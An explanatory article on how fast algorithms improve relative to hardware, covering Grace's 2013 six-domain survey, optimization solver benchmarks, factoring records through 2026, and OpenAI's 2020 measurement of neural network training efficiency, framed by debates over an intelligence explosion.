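# How fast do AI algorithms improve? The measurements of 2013 to 2020

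## What is algorithmic progress, and why did forecasters want to measure it?

A computer can get better at a task because its hardware improves or because its program does. Hardware progress increases the amount of computation that a machine or a dollar provides. Algorithmic progress lets a program achieve more with the same amount of computation or, equivalently, achieve the same result with less. Researchers call the amount of computation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. "Algorithm" is a loose term here that covers both new mathematical methods and better implementations of old ones.

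People have long measured hardware progress against Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, made the original prediction in 1965. Algorithms had no comparable measure, and in the 2010s some AI forecasters set out to find one. Katja Grace surveyed six areas of computing in 2013 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. The research project AI Impacts followed up on her work. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of the AI company OpenAI measured progress in neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples.

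### Separating the program from the machine

The cleaner way to isolate algorithmic progress is to run an old program and a new one on the same machine with the same problem, so that any difference in running time comes from the programs. But the old program has to run on that machine, and much early software was written for specific hardware. Robert Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, recalls that programmers in the 1970s wrote optimization software almost entirely in assembler, a low-level language specific to one type of computer.

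When nobody can rerun the old program, researchers can estimate algorithmic progress by taking the total improvement over some period and removing an estimate of the hardware's share. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, often had to use this method. She could usually assume that people ran their programs on good hardware for the time, and the rate at which hardware improves is well known.

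The weak point is the estimate of how much playing strength comes from faster hardware. Chess programs look ahead through a tree of possible moves, and a faster machine lets them look further. In a 1991 book on computer chess, David Levy and Monroe Newborn estimated that each extra level of search adds about 200 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. If they are right, faster hardware accounts for all of the best programs' improvement from 1978 to 1989. A decade of programmers' work would have contributed roughly nothing, which Grace finds implausible.

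### Grötschel's production plan

*Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, contains the most quoted comparison of progress in computers and in algorithms. Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin, supplied the example, a production-planning problem in linear programming. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest, when the cost and all the limits are weighted sums of the quantities the planner can choose. Grötschel's problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about one minute in 2003.

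That is a speedup of about 43 million times in 15 years. The council attributes a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and roughly 43,000 to better algorithms. The factors multiply because the new program needs one 43,000th of the work and the new machine does that work 1,000 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the gains add. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) quotes Bixby's remark that, for linear programming in general, three orders of magnitude from machines and three from algorithms make six.

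The 82 years is an estimated running time. The slides of Bixby (2015), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describe what is almost certainly the same problem, a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to solve the problem. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for the slower processors of 1988 gives just under 82 years. The algorithmic factor therefore seems to come from a direct test on the same type of machine, while the 82 years and the factor of 43 million also depend on an estimate of hardware improvement.

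The winning algorithm in 2003 was the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947. The improvement came from better implementation, for instance much better linear algebra for large problems in which most coefficients are zero.

### From a gain to a doubling time

Gains over different periods are hard to compare directly, so forecasters usually convert them to a doubling time, the time in which efficiency doubles (or the compute for a fixed result halves). After *n* doublings the total gain is 2 to the power *n*, so the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the gain, and

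doubling time = period ÷ log2(total gain).

For Grötschel's algorithmic factor, log2(43,000) is about 15.4. Fifteen years divided by 15.4 doublings gives 0.97 years, a little under 12 months. The hardware factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, or one every 18 months. (That is already faster than a strict two-year Moore's law, which would have given a factor of only about 180. Transistor density and the speed of a real program are different things.)

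The same calculation works for a broader test in Bixby's 2012 history, an average over a whole set of linear programs from 1988 to 2004. For each problem, he ran three algorithms and counted only the fastest.

| Case | Source of gain | Gain | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's problem, 15 years | Algorithms | 43,000 | 15.4 | 11.7 months |
| | Hardware | 1,000 | 10.0 | 18 months |
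| | Both | 43 million | 25.4 | 7 months |
| Bixby's test set, 16 years | Algorithms | 3,300 | 11.7 | 16 months |
| | Hardware | 1,600 | 10.6 | 18 months |

On the single problem, algorithms beat hardware by a factor of 43. Across the test set they beat it by a factor of two.

### Why one problem proves little

The gap between those two results is what we would expect if people are more likely to measure and report the problems that improved fast, a bias called a selection effect. Grace judged that Grötschel's example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". She trusted retrospective accounts less than competitions, whose organizers pick the problems before anyone knows the results.

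The council generalized from the case, concluding that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. Sherry and Thompson tested that claim in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, using 128 families of algorithms, each a group of methods for the same textbook problem. Just under half had improved little or not at all, while 13% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, far faster than hardware. Because the rates varied so widely, a conclusion based on a handful of cases depends heavily on which cases are chosen.

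The answer also depends on the size of the problem, since a better method often saves proportionally more on a larger input. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware in 17% of the families for inputs of a thousand items, and in 45% for inputs of a billion. Even a test of old and new programs on the same machine therefore depends on the problem size chosen, and a large modern problem makes the new program's advantage look bigger.

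Sherry and Thompson's measure also misses some progress, because they counted an improvement only when it lowered the theoretical worst-case growth in the number of steps as the input gets larger. Better engineering of the simplex method does not change that growth, so the 43,000-fold gain on Grötschel's problem would count as zero. Their work is good evidence that algorithms differ enormously, but weaker evidence of how much faster programs became in practice.

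A measured doubling time also may not hold in later years. The algorithmic gain on the production plan doubled about every 12 months between 1988 and 1997, and about every 11 months between 1997 and 2003. But according to Bixby's 2015 slides, linear programming algorithms had made little progress since 2004.

### Speeding up or slowing down?

Running time is a convenient measure because a ratio of times has an obvious meaning. Many tasks, and most of those in AI, have no such natural scale, and then the choice of measure can decide whether progress looks fast or slow. Grace illustrates this with chess. Suppose a program's speed doubles every two years for twenty years, a gain of 1,024. Three observers could describe the result quite differently:

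- One counts the board positions that the program examines per move. These also rise 1,024-fold, and the last two years add more than all the earlier ones together. Progress seems to explode.
- Another counts the levels of moves that it searches. Levy and Newborn estimated that one more level takes a sixfold increase in speed, so twenty years buy slightly less than four levels, in even steps.
- A third looks at the Elo rating. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other, trying to hold everything but speed constant. He found about 200 points per level between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and smaller gains above that. The rating climbs steadily and then starts to flatten.

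All three are right, and progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. The intuitive measure isn't necessarily the useful one. Grace notes that progress in machine translation had slowed when measured by percentage accuracy, but a point gained at 90% arguably adds more to a translator's usefulness than a point gained at 30%. To judge whether self-improvement would accelerate, she suggests measuring the output of research on the same scale as its input. If the input is computation, for example, the relevant output is how much more can now be done with each unit of computation.

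### The question of 2013

Forecasters wanted to measure algorithmic progress because of the idea that AI could improve itself. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the idea quantitative in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI. He asked how much additional thinking an AI system (or a population of them) could do if it used its thinking to develop faster computers and better algorithms for thinking.

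Yudkowsky illustrated why the answer matters with the first nuclear reactor, Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons that one neutron eventually produces through fission. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky described three cases for AI, using *k* as a metaphor for the return on thinking.

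If *k* is below 1, the process levels off. Suppose work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*), because each further gain takes exponentially more effort. If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithm is base 10, the first round yields 3 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the total improvement only to log(1,003), or about 3.001, and later rounds add almost nothing.

If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would eventually double every month to a year. On this view, no single system matters much, because the rest of the world contributes far more to AI research than any one AI does.

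If *k* is far above 1, one system could quickly pull ahead of everyone else by rewriting its own software or acquiring more hardware. Yudkowsky argues that human history understates the possible returns, because people reinvested the gains from farming and science in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons.

He did not claim to have settled the matter. He wanted each side to write down its assumed returns as a curve, so that historical observations could rule some of the curves out. In its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI said it had collected Grace's figures to provide data for this purpose.

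Grace's introduction relates the features of a progress curve to the kind of intelligence explosion one might expect. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, she writes, an intelligence explosion might also take half a year to five years. This inference is rough, because it treats one doubling on a benchmark as the whole transition, and the chess example shows how little a doubling can achieve. It does at least distinguish an explosion that takes weeks from one that takes generations. Changes in speed matter too, because progress that keeps slowing makes a sustained feedback loop less likely.

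How smoothly algorithms improve affects how abrupt the change would be and whether anyone would foresee it. If progress is smooth, rivals stay close to each other and last year's trend gives some indication of next year's. Large jumps would let a small group get ahead suddenly, and perhaps stay ahead.

How much progress a single insight brings matters for a similar reason. A lucky team could gain a decisive lead if most progress comes from a few big ideas that bring their benefits immediately. But if an idea takes years of tinkering to yield its benefits, others have time to copy it, and any lead depends largely on how freely groups share what they know.

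Even a perfect record of past progress would be a weak guide to research done by AI, as Grace says on her first page. AI researchers smarter than humans would probably be more productive, there could be far more of them, and the economic value of their work would attract more investment. These factors suggest faster progress than in the past. But progress could also fizzle, because the easy discoveries are made first.

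Fermi's pile shows how badly a simple extrapolation can fail. At a *k* of 1.0006, its neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control, because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Fermi knew this from the physics and could not have learned it from a graph of the pile's earlier behavior. Yudkowsky worried that nobody understands thinking the way Fermi understood neutrons.

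As a partial remedy, Grace looked at how progress depends on effort. Fields differ greatly in how many people work on them, so comparing fields might show what happens when the number of researchers grows. But effort was hard to measure. Even when a chess program has a single author, it is unclear how many hours went into it or how many of its ideas came from other people. Most of the data she could collect were therefore about results.

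## What did Katja Grace find in 2013, and how well have her figures held up?

Grace estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware to progress in the areas she surveyed. Counted in doublings, algorithms therefore account for a third to a half of the total. If hardware makes a program 1,024 times as fast (ten doublings), algorithms add another five to ten doublings, or a factor of 32 to 1,024. Later tests mostly show that the two contributions are similar in size, but they contradict several of her individual rates, and her account of machine learning became outdated almost immediately.

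Grace compiled her survey, which she called "a collection of first glances", from competition results, rating lists, record attempts and solver tests that other people had published, and she ran no programs herself.

| Domain | Evidence | Rate of improvement | How it separates algorithms from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | Competitions, 2007–2011 | 19% less time a year | Similar machines throughout |
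| Chess and Go | Rating lists, matches | About 50 Elo points and one stone a year | Subtracts an estimate for hardware |
| Factoring | Record attempts | 5.5 digits a year | No separation |
| Physics simulations | A 2004 report | Software about equal to hardware | Takes the report's own split |
| Mixed integer programming | Solver tests, 1991–2007 | Speed doubles every year | Apparently one machine |
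| Machine learning | Benchmark scores | Shrinking gains in accuracy | No separation |

The headline range is a judgment across these domains, so it can't be recomputed as an average. One domain, mixed integer programming, lies well outside the range. Its algorithms doubled in speed every year while hardware doubled every 18 to 24 months, so algorithms contributed 150 to 200% as much as hardware.

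### Satisfiability

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The task is to find values that make the whole formula true, or to prove that none exist. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or not B)" is true when exactly one of A and B is true. A formula with hundreds of variables has too many combinations to try them all, so SAT solvers depend on clever search.

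The SAT competition publishes the time that each program takes on each problem. From the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions, Grace took the 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions and were solved by at least one program. For each problem, she divided the fastest later time by the fastest earlier time. The ratio averaged 0.65 over two years, which means that times fell 19% per year and speed doubled about every 3.2 years. If hardware doubles every 18 to 24 months, SAT algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 60% as much as hardware, near the bottom of the headline range.

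Every problem counts equally in this average, whether it took a millisecond or an hour, because otherwise a few very long problems would have decided the result. But this gives too much weight to problems that some program happened to solve unusually quickly in the first year, so Grace expected the true rate to be higher. She also left out problems that no program could solve in the earlier year, which removes some of the biggest improvements.

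The average combines two periods with very different rates. Solving times fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. Because 138 of the 189 comparisons come from the slower period, giving the two periods equal weight would raise the overall figure to about 25% a year. The 2011 competition used a newer processor with more memory, but Grace doubted that this explained the difference.

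Solving times fell more for harder problems. They fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken under a second, 14% for those that had taken between 1 and 100 seconds, and 24% for longer ones. The competition also includes random problems, which organizers generate afresh each time, so programmers cannot tune their programs to them. For these, Grace compared the 25th and 75th percentiles of solving time for each type of problem, and found that they fell by 12% and 29% a year respectively.

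Grace's summary gives the range for SAT as 5 to 15% a year, and her conclusion gives roughly 10%. But only one of the three overall figures in her tables (19%, 12% and 29%) falls within that range, so quoting the summary understates her data.

Retrospective records appear to show much faster progress. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva listed one problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. But he chose his examples to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware he used. Another of his tables gives 311 seconds for the same problem with a 1994 solver. Even his collection includes a problem that stayed unsolved throughout.

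Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran a more direct test in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020). They compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. That is at or above the top of Grace's range and well above what her competition data imply, but those data cover only four years, so the two results do not seriously conflict.

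### Optimization

Mixed integer programming is linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to build. Grace's main source was a set of tests by Robert Bixby, who ran successive versions of the solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,852 real-world problems. He had started with a library of 2,791 and removed duplicates, many problems he considered too easy and a few he considered too hard. Some versions brought more than five times as much improvement as others.

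Hernandez and Brown extended the series in their 2020 study and found a doubling every 13 months. This is one of the longest records of algorithmic progress, but it comes largely from people who sell solvers. Bixby co-founded the companies behind both CPLEX and Gurobi, and vendors have an interest in showing that each version is faster. Developers also tune new versions on the kinds of problems in their test libraries. A time cap on each run, however, can make the recorded speedup much too small, because the tester may stop an old version after some hours on a problem that would take it a year.

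Thorsten Koch and colleagues tested old and new solvers against each other in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They found that algorithms for mixed integer programming had become about 50 times as fast, and hardware about 20 times as fast. For linear programming, the algorithms had become about 9 times as fast. A 50-fold gain over two decades is a doubling every three and a half years, much slower than a doubling every 13 months.

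Part of the gap comes from problems that the old programs cannot finish in a reasonable time but the new ones solve in seconds. Koch and colleagues warn that their averages considerably understate algorithmic progress for this reason. The true rate for integer programming is therefore probably between the two figures, depending on how much weight one gives to these problems.

Grace's ratio holds up better than her rate in this test. Algorithms contributed about 130% as many doublings as hardware for integer programming and 73% as many for linear programming. Both kinds of progress were slower than she had assumed, so the ratio between them changed less.

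### Chess and Go

The best chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. To find how much of this came from better algorithms, Grace had to estimate how much came from faster hardware. Comparisons of the same engine on different numbers of processors suggested a gain of 30 to 60 points per doubling, and according to folklore on chess programming forums, doubling processor speed added 60.

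If hardware doubles every 24 months and each doubling is worth 30 points, hardware accounts for 15 of the 50 points gained a year, or 30%. If it doubles every 18 months and each doubling is worth 60 points, it accounts for 40 points, or 80%. The algorithmic share could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 70%. Grace's estimate of about half is in the middle of this range, but the data hardly narrow the range down. Levy and Newborn's older figure of 200 points per level of search equals 77 points per doubling, which implied that programmers had contributed almost nothing.

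On equivalent machines, Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, rated about 200 points below the later Rybka 4.1, so software alone clearly brought large gains. Nearly all of the improvement after 2006 came in one jump in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 appeared. Two rating lists that had not changed their hardware rose sharply then, as did the Swedish list, which switched to faster computers at about the same time. From the Swedish list alone, one might conclude that hardware caused the whole jump.

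In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and programs needed about one stone fewer each year to play strong humans evenly. Progress was less regular in the Ing Challenge, a series of matches against strong young players. The handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change over another three years. Doubling the computation gave a Go program about 100 Elo points, enough to beat its slower copy about 65% of the time, with smaller gains at higher levels. Grace judged this consistent with hardware providing about half of the progress. Hardware's share is even less certain than in chess, because many of the ratings came from an online server where programs could run on any machine.

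### Factoring

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA encryption relies on this being hard for large numbers, and in 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of numbers as a challenge. Grace estimated that the record for the largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring*, a 2017 revision of her work, gives about 4.5 digits a year since 1970 and about 6 a year between 1988 and 2009. The long-run figure is lower largely because it includes the years after 2009, when nobody set a record.

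None of these rates measures algorithmic progress alone, because there was no limit on how much computing a record attempt could use. The amount used rose about ten-thousand-fold between 1990 and 2010. Computing per dollar probably rose even more, so the records roughly show what people could factor on a fixed budget. AI Impacts could not say how much of the progress came from hardware, and suggested comparing the computing used with the amount that theory predicts.

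A rough version of that calculation is possible. The standard method for large numbers is the number field sieve, and its running time for a number *N* grows approximately as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

Going from the 116-digit record of 1990 to the 232-digit record of 2009 multiplies this by about 1.4 million. The computing used rose only 10,000-fold, which leaves a factor of a little over 100 for algorithms, or about half as many doublings as computing. That would fit Grace's range, but it is not very reliable, because the formula omits terms that can hide large speedups and the 1990 record used an older method, the quadratic sieve.

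*Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) provides one cleaner test, because it holds hardware fixed. The paper reports a new factoring record and a record for the discrete logarithm, a related problem that the same sieve can solve. The new discrete logarithm was about 2.25 times as hard as the previous record, from 2016. On identical processors, the longest stage of the work would have taken about 3,100 core-years (one processor core running for a year), against 4,000 for the earlier problem. Adjusted for difficulty, that is a gain of about 2.9 times in roughly three years, or a doubling about every two years. The gain came from careful choice of parameters and from known techniques that earlier record attempts had not used. This is a single comparison and covers only one stage of the work.

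| Number | Digits | Year | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 232 | 2009 | Almost 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | 240 | 2019 | About 950 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 2020 | About 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | September 2026 | About 13 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | September 2026 | About 30 GPU-years |

(The names are inconsistent because some count decimal digits and others count bits. The processors also differ between rows.)

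Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. As kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the number field sieve, with a heavily optimized version of existing open-source software. He moved the most demanding steps to GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and AI coding agents helped him write and tune the code. Lu estimates that sieving was about ten times cheaper than in the best earlier public work.

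Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team behind RSA-250, told Scientific American, in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation. That would be some 8,000 core-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 of the older cores. The mathematical method was the same as before. The chips and the code both contributed to the speedup, but we can't tell how much each contributed without testing the old and new programs on one machine.

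Sixteen days later, Weis factored RSA-896 using Claude, the AI model of his employer, Anthropic, as he describes in *RSA-896* (2026). According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs, and the run took ten days. The GPUs would otherwise have been idle, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) instead describes Claude's part as coordinating computing capacity. Neither Eisele nor Newsroom America credits Claude with a new algorithm. By the formula above, RSA-896 should be about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260, and it took about 2.2 times as many GPU-years. If the GPUs were similar, nearly all of the gain in efficiency had already come with RSA-260.

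*Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, also lists another 270-digit number that Lu factored in November, and describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break". Some of this is still algorithmic progress under the loose definition, which includes better implementations. A stronger candidate for a better method is a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, which Google DeepMind's AI agents found while working with cryptographers (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

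The record has grown by about 2.3 digits a year since 2009, down from an earlier rate of 6. Algorithms did not necessarily stall, because fewer people may have tried to set records after RSA Security ended its challenge, and the prizes with it, in 2007.

### Which problems get measured

For physics, Grace used a 2004 report by David Keyes and colleagues in which software and hardware had contributed about equally to simulations of magnetic fusion. The report seemed intended to win support for such simulations, so she assumed that its examples were skewed toward fast progress.

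She had the same worry about much of her material. Integer programming had attracted attention partly because it had improved so much. Competitions with problems set in advance have a subtler bias, because people work on whatever is scored. Her example is speech recognition, where accuracy in one setting is easy to measure but the range of settings a program can handle is hard to measure, though users care about both. She advised readers to treat many of her estimates as optimistic, but noted that an optimistic sample can still be a useful guide to how fast progress gets at the high end.

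Sherry and Thompson's wider sample supports this caution. Nearly half of the algorithm families in it had barely improved, whereas Grace's domains are mostly ones where people compete or keep records. Their measure ignores better engineering, so it cannot show that her figures are too high for the domains she chose, but their results do make 50 to 100% a poor guess for an algorithm picked at random.

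AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) gives the same range "with low confidence" and says the project had not recently examined the topic. It adds little support for the 2013 estimate because it repeats the figure without testing it.

### Machine learning

Grace reported "steeply diminishing" gains in accuracy across much of machine learning. Programs that parse sentences went from 60–77% accuracy in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but had reached only about 93% by 2008 (on tests that are not strictly comparable). The computer scientist Ernest Davis described a similar pattern in language and vision, where a simple method does fairly well, moderate effort improves it, and every further point is hard to gain. In speech recognition, the researcher Roger Moore thought that error rates for ordinary conversation were leveling off at 20 to 50%.

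Grace's timing was unlucky, because in October 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom. She quotes a 2013 email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who wrote that the field was stunned to see 15% error "when everyone else gets 25%". He credited a well-established kind of network and a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs". In her summary, Grace mentions faster recent progress on some vision tasks, but she still found that progress was generally slowing. By 2017, AI Impacts was warning readers that machine learning had changed since she wrote.

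Percentage accuracy was also a poor measure of algorithmic progress. It cannot go above 100, so gains must shrink eventually, and it can rise because of more training data or faster computers. In two studies of transcribing broadcast news, the error rate fell by a steady amount each time the training data grew by a constant factor. To calculate a doubling time like the one for SAT, Grace would have had to know how much compute successive programs needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy, and she had no such data.

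## How did OpenAI measure progress in neural networks in 2020, and was its figure right?

OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute successive neural networks needed to reach the same accuracy, which Grace could not do. On one image-recognition task, the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The figure is reasonable for that task, although it depends on some debatable choices. It was probably too low as a rate for AI in general, since most later estimates are between 2 and 6 times a year.

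### The calculation

The benchmark was ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, meaning the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained open-source versions of later networks from scratch and noted when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. Training compute is the number of operations per image, times the number of images, times the number of epochs (passes through the training images).

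AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. Both used the same 1.28 million images, so that number cancels out:

(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) = 69.3 ÷ 1.56 ≈ 44.

EfficientNet therefore needed about 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations per image. The networks that held the record in between got there in different ways:

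| Network | Date | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per image | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did more than twice as much work on each image as AlexNet but learned from far fewer passes.

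A 44-fold gain in seven years is about 5.5 doublings. Moore's law would give 3.5 doublings, or an 11-fold gain, over the same period. Algorithms contributed roughly one and a half times as many doublings as hardware, above the 50 to 100% of hardware's contribution that Grace had estimated for other fields.

The paper's appendix gives AlexNet's total as 266.1 teraflop/s-days, but the unit appears to be wrong. A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 operations. Multiplying the epochs, images per epoch and operations per image, then tripling the result to include the step that corrects the network, gives 266 × 10^15 operations. That is 3.1 teraflop/s-days, the figure in OpenAI's blog post on the study. Every row has the same error, so the ratio of 44 is unaffected.

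Hernandez and Brown credit five techniques for the gain:

- Batch normalization keeps the values passing between layers in a steady range. Its inventors had reported a 14-fold saving on a similar task.
- Residual connections let information skip over layers.
- Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections in a network. They credit it with at least the 4.3-fold gain of GoogLeNet.
- Appropriate scaling means matching the size of the network to the task. Shrinking ResNet-50, a larger network from 2015, made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's level.
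- Architecture search uses a program to find a good network design. EfficientNet, which relied on it, was 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet.

This division of credit is rough. OpenAI tested only a few of these features by removing them, and otherwise relied partly on what the inventors said about their own work. It also counted only the final training run, which leaves out the computation used to search for EfficientNet's design.

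### How much depends on the details

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and the remaining 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If its creators had stopped at 62, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold, and the doubling time would have been only slightly longer, at about 17 months.

The learning rate, which sets how strongly a network adjusts itself after each batch of images, matters more. The standard schedule cut it tenfold every 30 epochs, and many of the later networks matched AlexNet at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet. This often multiplied the measured gain by 2 to 4. If ShuffleNet v2 had needed 31 epochs instead of 20, its gain would have been 16-fold rather than 25-fold. GoogLeNet's would have fallen from 4.3-fold to 1.1-fold.

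The EfficientNet figure came from one of the network's creators, Mingxing Tan, who shortened the warmup, an initial period with a reduced learning rate, from five epochs to one. The usual warmup would have lasted longer than the whole four-epoch run. The change is defensible, because the aim was to find how little compute a network needs, and the old schedule wasted much of it. AlexNet probably had less to gain from faster early learning, since it had to reach its own final accuracy. Still, the result depends on how much effort someone puts into tuning each network for this unusual target.

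Other choices made the gain look smaller. Hernandez and Brown did little tuning themselves, and their copy of AlexNet seems to have had better initial settings than the original. They also did not count the gains from methods that let networks train with less precise, and therefore faster, arithmetic.

### Other tasks

To see whether the rate depended on the accuracy level, Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. They report a tenfold gain in about four years, or a doubling every 17 months, and were surprised that this was so close to 16 months. But the table in OpenAI's post lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for its successor, a ratio of 23. If those two entries are right, efficiency doubled about every 12 months. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, so the agreement with the 16-month figure is less reliable than it appears.

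Translation improved faster. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most modern language models, matched an English-to-French system called Seq2Seq with 61 times less compute, three years after Seq2Seq appeared. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 4 each year. The old result came from an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, which takes a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy. Part of the 61-fold gain may come from no longer needing an ensemble.

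The game results cover much shorter periods, and each comes from a single team. A year after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached the same strength at Go with about 8 times less compute. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 with 5 times less compute after two or three months. Some of that reduction came from the rules being more stable, because the game's publisher had changed them about every two weeks during the original training. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing these rates with those of a whole research field.

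### Effective compute

The 44-fold figure excludes the advance made by AlexNet itself, because no earlier program had reached its accuracy and so there was no earlier amount of compute to compare. Hernandez and Brown think this is the main reason that their method underestimates progress. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. But nobody has run that experiment, and the number is hard to interpret if the old method might never have worked at all.

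They also combined their result with the growth in computing budgets to get "effective compute", which is the compute used multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. With 2012 as the base, effective compute for 2018 is roughly the compute someone would have needed to match 2018 results by only scaling up 2012 models, with more data and some tuning but no new ideas.

The figure for compute growth came from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute". It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had risen 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Dario Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations directly where possible. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' speed, which they usually assumed was a third of the peak. They aimed to be correct within a factor of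 2 to 3.

Multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in compute by ShuffleNet's 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency gives a 7.5 million-fold rise in effective compute. The calculation uses ShuffleNet because EfficientNet did not yet exist in 2018. About 18 doublings came from compute and fewer than 5 from algorithms, so algorithms account for about a fifth of the doublings.

Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. It applies an efficiency gain from image recognition to training runs that were mostly for other tasks, including Go. They thought the 25-fold efficiency gain was probably too low, because progress in translation was faster and the measure gave no credit for new capabilities. The 300,000-fold growth in compute applies only to the very largest training runs. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, later found that compute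 doubled about every six months across a broader set of models. At that rate, it would grow only a little more than 1,000-fold over the same five years.

### Does the accuracy level matter?

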